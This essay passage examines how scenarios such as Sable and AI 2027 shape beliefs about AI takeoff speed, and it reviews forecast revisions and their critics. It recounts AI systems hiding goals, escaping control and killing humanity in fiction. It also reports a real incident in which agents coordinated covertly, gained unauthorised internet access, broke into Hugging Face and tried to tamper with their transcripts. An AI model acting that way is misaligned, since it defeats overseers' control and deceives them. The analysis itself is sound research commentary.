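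Absorption in a story, which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called "transportation" in a 2000 paper, can also affect beliefs. Their main story, based on a real case, describes a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who reported being more absorbed agreed more with what the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Telling readers that the story was fiction generally made no difference.

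The absorbed readers may already have agreed with the story. So in the last of their four experiments, with 258 people, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs also moved less towards the story. A 2014 meta-analysis by Tom van Laer and colleagues found the same broad link between absorption and belief across dozens of studies, though many of those studies measured absorption without manipulating it.

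Green and Brock also asked readers to mark anything in the story that rang false, and the more absorbed readers marked less. A reader absorbed in a scenario is therefore probably worse at finding an impossible step in it, which is a critic's main job.

### One path and many paths

In the ten-step story from earlier, each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before. Suppose four of the steps are the premises of a fast takeoff: AI can do the research, returns stay high, chips don't run short and the rounds of improvement become short. The other six are plot details: a particular company gets there first, it does so in 2028, it keeps the model secret, a rival steals it, an employee tells the newspapers, and the president lets the company carry on. The whole story has a probability of about 11 per cent ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). A reader convinced by the story who gives it 50 per cent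 makes the same mistake as the students who thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that a fast takeoff has an 11 per cent chance. If the plot has no effect on the premises, the four premises together have a probability of $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent. The company could be a different one, the year could be 2031 and the employee could keep quiet. There may also be routes that use none of this story's steps. In general,

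$$P(\text{outcome}) = P(\text{this path}) + P(\text{every other path})$$

If worlds that depart from the story still have a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, the total probability of a fast takeoff is $0.107 + 0.893 \times 0.3$, or about 37 per cent. The story's 11 per cent probability is only a lower limit on that total.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead if people choose the numbers carelessly. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages. With an even chance at each, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 per cent. Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than people thought, so the odds at the fourth should be better than they first looked. Trump won the nomination, though one outcome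 can't show that the 2 per cent estimate was wrong.

The premises of a takeoff are probably linked in the same way. If AI automated all AI research and returns turned out to be high, we would learn that AI was much better at research than sceptics expected. Such an AI might also be good at saving chips and shortening training runs. Someone who gives the last two premises, about chips and training time, the same odds they would give them today will underestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

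Tversky and Kahneman argue that scenarios make a plan's success, which needs a series of likely steps, seem more probable than its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. If ten unrelated problems each have a 10 per cent chance of stalling a takeoff, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent. But none of the ten would make a compelling story alone, and "something went wrong" is too vague to be one. The same bias affects stories in which a company keeps control of its AI through a series of sensible precautions, since a single failure could be enough to lose control.

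### Experiments on stories about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk about AI catastrophe distracts people from problems that already exist, as critics often worry. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

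The result is good evidence against the claim that worries compete for a fixed amount of attention, at least over the few minutes of a survey. It doesn't settle whether politicians and newspapers, with their limited time and space, would also address both. A headline also contains very little narrative.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about extinction stories, arguing that they haven't produced sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how they themselves fit in. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they judge a message by whether it gets people to engage. Whether a story does that doesn't show whether its account of takeoff is accurate.

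The two sets of findings are compatible, since a headline can raise someone's concern without leading them to act. Neither study measured how a long scenario affects a reader's estimate of takeoff speed.

### A long argument that changed few minds

If a mention of Poland can triple a professional's estimate, weeks of discussion might move people's estimates of AI risk a good deal. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned group were experts on AI and other large risks. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. Participants read one another's arguments, discussed them at length and looked for future events that would change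 their minds. The median expert spent 31 hours on the project, and the median superforecaster spent 80.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times theirs by the end.

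The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point.

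The groups were far closer over a much longer period. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the first question covered a narrower set of disasters. Still, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises, some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how quickly AI will transform the world, and so partly about takeoff speed.

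The results probably differed from those in Istanbul because of what people already believed. Most of the forecasters in 1982 had no settled view on whether the superpowers would break off relations the following year, so a single cause could make a large difference. The participants in 2023 had been chosen because they disagreed, and most had heard the main arguments before. With only 22 participants, the study is limited evidence about people in general, but it suggests that a new scenario will affect newcomers to the subject much more than people who have argued about it for years.

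### Fictional evidence and neglected possibilities

Yudkowsky, a leading popularizer of the idea of an intelligence explosion, warned about stories like these in a 2007 essay. He objected to people citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the films were examples of what AI does. Screenwriters choose events to entertain an audience, so the events in a film aren't a sample of possible futures. A storyteller also has to choose one event at each point, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Even people who reject a film may be influenced by it if they start from its picture of the future and adjust a few details.

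In *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay from the same period, Yudkowsky suggests that readers count the details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. The habit is a good one and applies equally to Yudkowsky's own scenario of a full intelligence explosion.

Concrete scenarios may also improve forecasts. In Istanbul, the forecasters who saw only the outcome may have forgotten about Poland. If so, the story improved their colleagues' estimates by reminding them of it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could be highly misleading as a way to assess probabilities, but they also recognised that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

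People are likely to neglect takeoff in this way. According to *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a 2026 paper, unprecedented and highly nonlinear futures are especially hard to imagine. People may understand a projection, such as "Progress might become ten times faster", without being able to imagine what it would be like, whereas they can follow a sequence of causes. A manager who pictures a year in which a new model arrives every five weeks will soon ask who is going to test them all.

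Concrete details can also expose an author's mistakes, such as Solomonoff's failure to set a minimum length for each round of his loop. An economist can double a variable for chip supply without thinking about factories, but a novelist who has a company double its supply of chips in June must decide where the chips came from.

Both views can be right because they concern different readers. Someone who has never considered that AI might automate AI research learns of a real possibility from a story about it, and should raise their estimate. Someone who considered it long ago learns much less from a version with a named company and a stolen model. If that person's estimate also rises, the details are probably responsible. Readers can check by estimating the outcome without the story, as the first group in Istanbul did, or by imagining an equally detailed world in which research stalls. The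 second check is useful because most readers of AI scenarios picture only one ending, just as Carroll's students each pictured only one winner of the election.

### Sable and the September 2026 paper

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on a huge number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable comes to want things that Galvanic never intended, hides this, escapes, and gathers money and human helpers. It later releases a disease that gives people cancer, which makes humanity depend on AI for treatments, and in the end everyone dies.

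Yudkowsky and Soares don't present these events as a forecast. They compare the situation to playing a very strong chess program, where a weak player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This is the argument about many paths again, and it is a fair defence against someone who multiplies the probabilities of the story's steps and concludes that extinction is unlikely. However, it makes the story nearly irrelevant as evidence. Confidence about the chess program comes from a long record of games, and there is no such record for superhuman AI, so the claim that nearly all paths end in extinction has to rest on the arguments in the rest of the book.

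The story also contains little information about takeoff speed. For much of the story, Sable avoids creating a more intelligent successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its aims. A reader could find every page believable and still have no view on returns, bottlenecks or loop time. Yet someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well feel that takeoff will be fast.

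Chan and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in their September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They describe a mechanism, list the frictions that could stop it and assess the evidence on each, but despite the title they tell no story. The closest they come to a thought experiment is a remark that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. As the argument about slow companies showed, little follows from that about the effect of adding researchers.

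One memorable estimate is that if AI did all the research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the model behind this estimate, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months.

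The result is sensitive to that percentage. If each doubling took 88 per cent as long as the one before, the tenfold speed-up would take almost three years. The percentage depends on the returns parameter, $r$, for which Chan and colleagues use central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range extends below the threshold of 1. Their calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data. They state all of this, some of it in the notes.

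Striking numbers tend to spread more widely than the conditions attached to them. In the Axios report *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) mentions near the top that a year's advances could occur in a matter of weeks, and explains further down that the explosion is far from certain and that a lack of computing power or slow training runs could prevent it. This is reasonable journalism, but "a year in five weeks" is itself a small scenario, and people can repeat it without remembering any of the assumptions.

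Chan and colleagues describe a real incident, unlike the book's fictional story of Sable. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is as vivid as fiction, but because it really happened, it is evidence that AI systems can escape the limits set for them. It is still only one case, which Chan and colleagues chose because it was alarming, and it concerns control of AI, not the speed of takeoff.

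Chan and colleagues give no overall probability of an intelligence explosion and leave defining it precisely to future work. Their warning therefore can't yet be scored as a forecast, regardless of how many eminent people signed it. They ask for company data that could replace some of the guesses.

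## AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast takeoff month by month, with enough dates and numbers for readers to compare it with real events. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario. He worked on it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. They published it on 3 April 2025, and JD Vance, the American vice president, soon said he had read it.

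### The story and its numbers

AI 2027 is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and never stops learning, and China soon steals a copy. In March, Agent-3 takes over the company's coding. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each is better at it than any person. Agent-4 appears to obey its makers but has goals of its own. An insider tells the newspapers about this in October, and the company and the government have to decide whether to carry on.

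In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses ahead because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals, and in mid-2030 the AI that by then controls the world kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain slows down long enough to build an AI whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and begins to settle space, though fewer than a hundred executives and officials hold most of the power.

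The progress multiplier, which here covers only research on algorithms, rises at each stage.

| Date in the story | Stage | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 helps with most research | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: matches the best engineer on any coding task, and is much faster and cheaper | 4 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: can replace every human researcher | 25 |
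| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

At the last of these speeds, OpenBrain makes more than five years of ordinary progress every day.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process repeated. The race ending was written first. The other was added to give a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and AI 2027 recommends neither ending.

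AI 2027 also draws on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 war games, in which players act as companies and governments. Such games can show how a president might react to an AI that does years of research in a week. But someone has to set the AI's rate of improvement before the players can react to it, so the games are better evidence for the scenario's politics than for its takeoff speed.

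Kokotajlo's record is a better reason to take the story seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario in which he predicted reasoning in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But those predictions concerned fairly ordinary progress. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative, because after its first two years the feedback loop drives AI progress.

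### What the supplements argue for

The story itself assumes all four premises of a fast takeoff. It takes for granted, for example, that Agent-3 can code and that returns are high. The arguments are in five supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed the supplements, even though they turn a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate.

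The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, which is the first part of the automation premise. One of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

For the rest of the takeoff, AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from how long each step would take if humans did all the work on software. It puts the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher at 19 years, and the step from there to superintelligence at 95. The multipliers then compress these times. Suppose a step would take humans $H$ years, and the multiplier climbs from $m_1$ to $m_2$ by the same percentage for each unit of work done. The calendar time is

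$$t = H \times \frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

If the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250, 19 years shrink to 3.6 months, and if it climbs from 250 to 2,000, 95 years shrink to about two months. In the story, these periods last three months and one month, respectively.

But the estimates of human working time are very uncertain. The 80 per cent interval for the first of these steps runs from 2.3 to 380 years, which the formula converts into two weeks to six years. For the second, it runs from 2.4 to a million years, which becomes a day and a half to almost 1,700 years. The story shows only the events of November and December 2027, and the uncertainty is much clearer in the supplement.

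These human working times already allow for discoveries getting harder, so they include the returns premise. AI 2027 derives its returns parameter, $r$, crudely from its estimate of how long humans would need to get from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, so $r$ isn't a separate measurement.

The multipliers for research speed in AI 2027 depend on the bottleneck premise. Agent-4's copies do the work of 15 million people at ordinary speed, which is 3,750 times as much labour as before if OpenBrain had 4,000 researchers. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, the substitution formula from the discussion of compute implies that research would go 61 times as fast if $\rho$ is 0, 13 times as fast if it is −0.2, and not quite twice as fast if it is −1. The story's multipliers rise from 25 in August to 250 in November, so they need $\rho$ to be close to 0. If $\rho$ is −0.2, research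 can't go more than 32 times as fast however much labour is added, and the story's last two stages never happen.

A possible reply is that better researchers also choose better experiments, so they get more from each chip. This is plausible, and such "research taste" later became the centre of the AI 2027 model. But the second half of the takeoff then depends on how far research taste can improve beyond that of the best humans, which nobody had observed in 2025.

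The AI 2027 forecasters argued least for the loop-time premise. Until August 2026, every software improvement in their models took effect at once. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then added the time a company needs to train a new model with its new methods. Very fast takeoffs became less likely in the models, as Ord's work on generation times would suggest.

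### Long odds and most likely paths

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the story effective fiction that borrows the look of science. Marcus objects that the authors describe one future without saying how likely it is, or how likely the alternatives are. To show how much this matters, he supposes that the dark ending needs eight independent developments and gives each a 5 per cent chance. The chance of all eight is then

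$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about one in 26 billion.

Marcus chose the 5 per cent figure for each step as an illustration and thinks it generous. If each of the eight steps had an 80 per cent chance instead, the same calculation would give a 17 per cent chance of all eight happening, so his result mostly reflects how unlikely he finds each step. The calculation also covers only this one path.

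The complaint about missing probabilities is fair to the main text but less so to the supplements. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* compares three forecasts from one of the supplement's models, each with an 80 per cent interval. The median for the superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for his colleague Nikola Jurkovic, and 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose interval extended beyond 2050. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving the AI's exact goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

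Marcus also doubted that useful research agents would exist by the end of 2025 and expected them to remain "just a demo" for years. He was wrong, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026.

Marcus has a stronger objection to how AI 2027 gets from one agent to the next. Agent-2 gets better by training on data that other copies produce, and Marcus points out that this works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but not for predicting the effects of a tariff. His objection makes the last step, to superiority at *every* cognitive task, considerably harder to believe, though it doesn't rule out an explosion in AI research, much of which is code.

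MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is a note by one researcher, who doesn't speak for the institute and largely shares the fears of the scenario's writers. It points out that none of those writers expected events to go this fast. They built the scenario by repeatedly asking for the most plausible next step, and people who plan large projects this way usually finish late. The note calls the story "unrealistically smooth", with no war over Taiwan and no chief executive exposed as a criminal. Any one such event is unlikely, but something of the kind will probably happen, and surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up.

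Suppose, for example, that a takeoff has five stages, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of taking three months and a 40 per cent chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the more likely option will describe a takeoff of 15 months. That is the most probable sequence, but its probability is only about 8 per cent. The median takeoff has two slow stages and lasts 33 months. This is also the most likely total, because there are ten ways to have two slow stages and only one way to have none. So a scenario that follows the most likely option at each step can end earlier than both the median and the most likely date.

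*AI 2027* set the intelligence explosion earlier than its authors' median forecasts, as they acknowledged from the start. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working, and that the other authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. It is reasonable to publish such a scenario, but the year in the title makes it easy to forget that it isn't a median forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note about this to the scenario's front page.

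### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism of the supplements came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and who read the timelines model's code as well as its description. In one version of the model, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T_0$ the first doubling time and $\alpha$ the 10 per cent reduction, the horizon at time $t$ is

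$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The same sum made Solomonoff's loop end in infinity. The bracketed term reaches zero at $t = T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite regardless of its starting value.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years, as Lifland assumed. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches that horizon in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower, it takes about 45 months, so an AI that could barely do anything would be only eight months behind. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the lower start would add more than 13 years. The result therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on the data about what AI can do now.

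The authors gave this accelerating curve a probability of around 40 per cent. Titotal found their reasons weak and noted that the 10 per cent figure had no range of uncertainty, although the result depends heavily on it. One of the authors' arguments, about the shrinking delay between training an AI model and releasing it, counted against the curve. A graph they had circulated to illustrate their forecasting model didn't show a typical run.

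Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that several of these were real mistakes. They dropped the argument about release delays, apologised for the graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but still argued that progress in time horizons should eventually speed up, because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years should take fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. They also thought it better to guess at an important factor than to leave it out for lack of data. Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, and still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

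Both sides have a point. Leaving the feedback from AI to AI research out of a model is also a guess, because it sets the feedback to zero. But readers had reason to think the date came from the data, when much of it came from the authors' judgement, expressed in an equation. Titotal had also criticised how much the model let AI speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland, who hadn't had time to examine that part closely, said the speed-up seemed reasonable, but it later turned out to be the model's largest single error.

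### Defenders who stand still

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets aside the timeline and criticizes the race ending. He argues that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers in the story while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. In his view, a world with such advanced medicine should also have good defences against a plague.

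He estimates that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he estimates is enough to stop even measles. He makes similar arguments about software and persuasion. Defenders with good AI could find bugs in their own code before releasing it, and people could use their own AI to check what a smarter one tells them.

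Whether the defenders could resist an attack depends largely on how far behind the second-best AI is. At a multiplier of 250, a three-month lead equals more than 60 years of ordinary research, so a fast takeoff could leave the defenders helpless even if they kept improving. But the attack comes two and a half years after superintelligence arrives, and if capability has levelled off by then, the rivals have had time to catch up. Kokotajlo has since said that he doesn't expect any company to have a lead as large as OpenBrain's, which strengthens Buterin's objection. None of this affects the four premises, since takeoff could be as fast as the story describes without ending in extinction.

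### How the forecasts moved

The authors have revised their dates several times, and newspapers have often compared forecasts of different milestones. Four matter here. The main one in 2025 was the superhuman coder. The authors later preferred the *automated coder*, a somewhat less demanding milestone that a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would prefer its AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, which is what the authors now mean by AGI, at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

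| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
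| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first large revision came at the end of December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new model. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. On Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from revising the speed-ups in AI research before that milestone. The old model had, through an oversight, treated software research as if it never got harder, and a bug had exaggerated the intermediate speed-ups. Accounting for the compute that experiments need added another year. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added a year, and new estimates, mainly for time horizons, added the last one.

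So for the years before the superhuman coder, the 2025 timeline had assumed away much of what the returns and bottleneck premises are about. The authors say these corrections changed their views more than anything that happened in the world since April.

The new model also changed the takeoff, though this attracted much less notice. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improves. By the simple formula for doubling times, those ratios correspond to an $r$ of about 2 and an $r$ of about 0.8, though the two models don't measure quite the same thing. The central estimate thus fell from above the threshold of $r = 1$ to below it. Doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations, and in 17 per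 cent they shortened at least as fast as in the old model. Growing compute could still lead to superintelligence, but more slowly.

Press reports focused on the predicted year. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that these reports compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median-style figure from the new one, and mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The group accepts part of the blame because it had never displayed its old medians prominently. On a proper comparison, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI had moved two to three years later since AI 2027 was published, and Lifland's about four years later.

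*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the story's first nine months with events. Measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The predicted score on one well-known coding test was 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon was almost exactly on the path of the intended model, but well behind the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. Most of the descriptive predictions had come true, such as the prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable.

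AI's contribution to the pace of research, the measure that matters most for takeoff, was among the furthest behind the forecast. By their estimate, it had reached only about 17 per cent of what AI 2027 predicted, mainly because they now thought AI had been helping much less in early 2025 than they had supposed. An average that mixes this figure with revenue and data centres is a poor guide to the feedback loop.

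The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gives several reasons. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This may well have been right, but it was a judgement about one model rather than a measurement. With four-month doublings, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

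By August the authors had found a better starting point, the *coding uplift*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the result depends much less on an arbitrary threshold than it did with time horizons.

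Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. However, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. If the same judgement shaped all three forecasts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

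Within three months they had a surprise. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a figure that high so soon. They calculate that it is five months *ahead* of the story. (That can sound odd beside the multiplier of 4 for March 2027, but the story's multipliers are for algorithms alone, while overall progress also depends on the growth of compute.)

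In the update, all the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2-fold in May, because many of the fastest simulations had risen too steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

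The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thought people who changed their minds so much over one report had been ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### What moving dates can test

The AI 2027 group moved its forecast dates several years later, then moved them earlier again within twelve months. The group could discover its errors only because it had published numbers. Marcus's doubts about research agents were also specific enough to be proved wrong.

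The swings do show that no single median deserves much weight. Lifland's date for the superhuman coder moved by five years when the forecasters corrected their model, and the August version then gave very low odds to the result METR reported in November. One surprise of that size doesn't refute a model, but the forecasters haven't settled on an explanation for it, so their new dates come partly from a model they know went wrong somewhere.

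Most of these revisions concern *when* AI will be able to do AI research, whereas takeoff speed concerns how fast AI improves afterwards. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, but superintelligence takes another eight years, AI 2027 will have been badly wrong about takeoff despite getting the coder's date right. If the coder arrives in 2032 and superintelligence follows nine months later, the scenario's account of takeoff will have been right, even though its date for the coder was five years too early.

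The February grading has the same limitation. It covers 2025, when even in the story AI hardly affected the pace of research. Lifland and Kokotajlo stretched the rest of the story by the same factor to get a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the pace from before the feedback loop will hold once the loop begins.

Testing the mechanism means checking the intervals between milestones. In the story, the superhuman researcher follows the superhuman coder by five months, and the next two intervals are three months and one month. If the first interval actually took two years, that would be strong evidence against the rest, regardless of when the superhuman coder arrived. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the whole takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, was still about a year, and Lifland's was about two. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had expected little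 evidence on takeoff speeds in the coming year and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the input values.

The November figure comes closest to an exception. It suggests that AI's contribution to research is growing quickly, as the scenario requires. But that contribution can grow because AI is taking on more of the work, and this growth will end when there is no more work for it to take on. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on the returns to research, which the figure doesn't measure.

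### AI 2027 and the five checks

On the first check, the main text of AI 2027 treats the premises together, and only the supplements examine them separately. The main text shows that automation, high returns, enough compute and short rounds can occur together in a world with ordinary politics. This is a reply to the objection that the whole idea is incoherent.

AI 2027 does badly on the second check, as nearly all scenarios do, because it changes several things at once. Between January and September 2027, OpenBrain gets better agents, more chips and a new way for its AI to think without words, while China steals a model and the government takes an interest. The two endings are closer to a controlled comparison because they share everything up to one decision, but they differ in how people respond to a takeoff that is already under way.

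Kokotajlo and colleagues state their background conditions better than most scenario authors. They give the size of OpenBrain's lead, the number of AI copies and how fast each one thinks. The important omission was the time that training takes, which they added to the model 16 months later.

The takeoff in AI 2027 depends on how long each research step would take humans. Many other details could change without affecting it. OpenBrain could be Chinese, the theft could fail and the year could be 2031. AI 2027 estimates that the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher would need 19 years of human work, but its interval also allows 380. In that case OpenBrain would spend six years on the step instead of a few months, and the president who has to decide in October 2027 would leave office long before superintelligence arrived.

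The conclusion about speed therefore depends on those working times and on the multipliers, both of which are based mostly on judgement. The authors say that data support only some of the inputs to their newer model and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo has said that he would most like to extrapolate from a series of careful studies, one every six months, of how much AI speeds up the engineers who build it.

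## What measurements inside AI companies show

METR ran a study close to the one Kokotajlo wanted, but it measured a whole company's progress rather than how much AI helps individual engineers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

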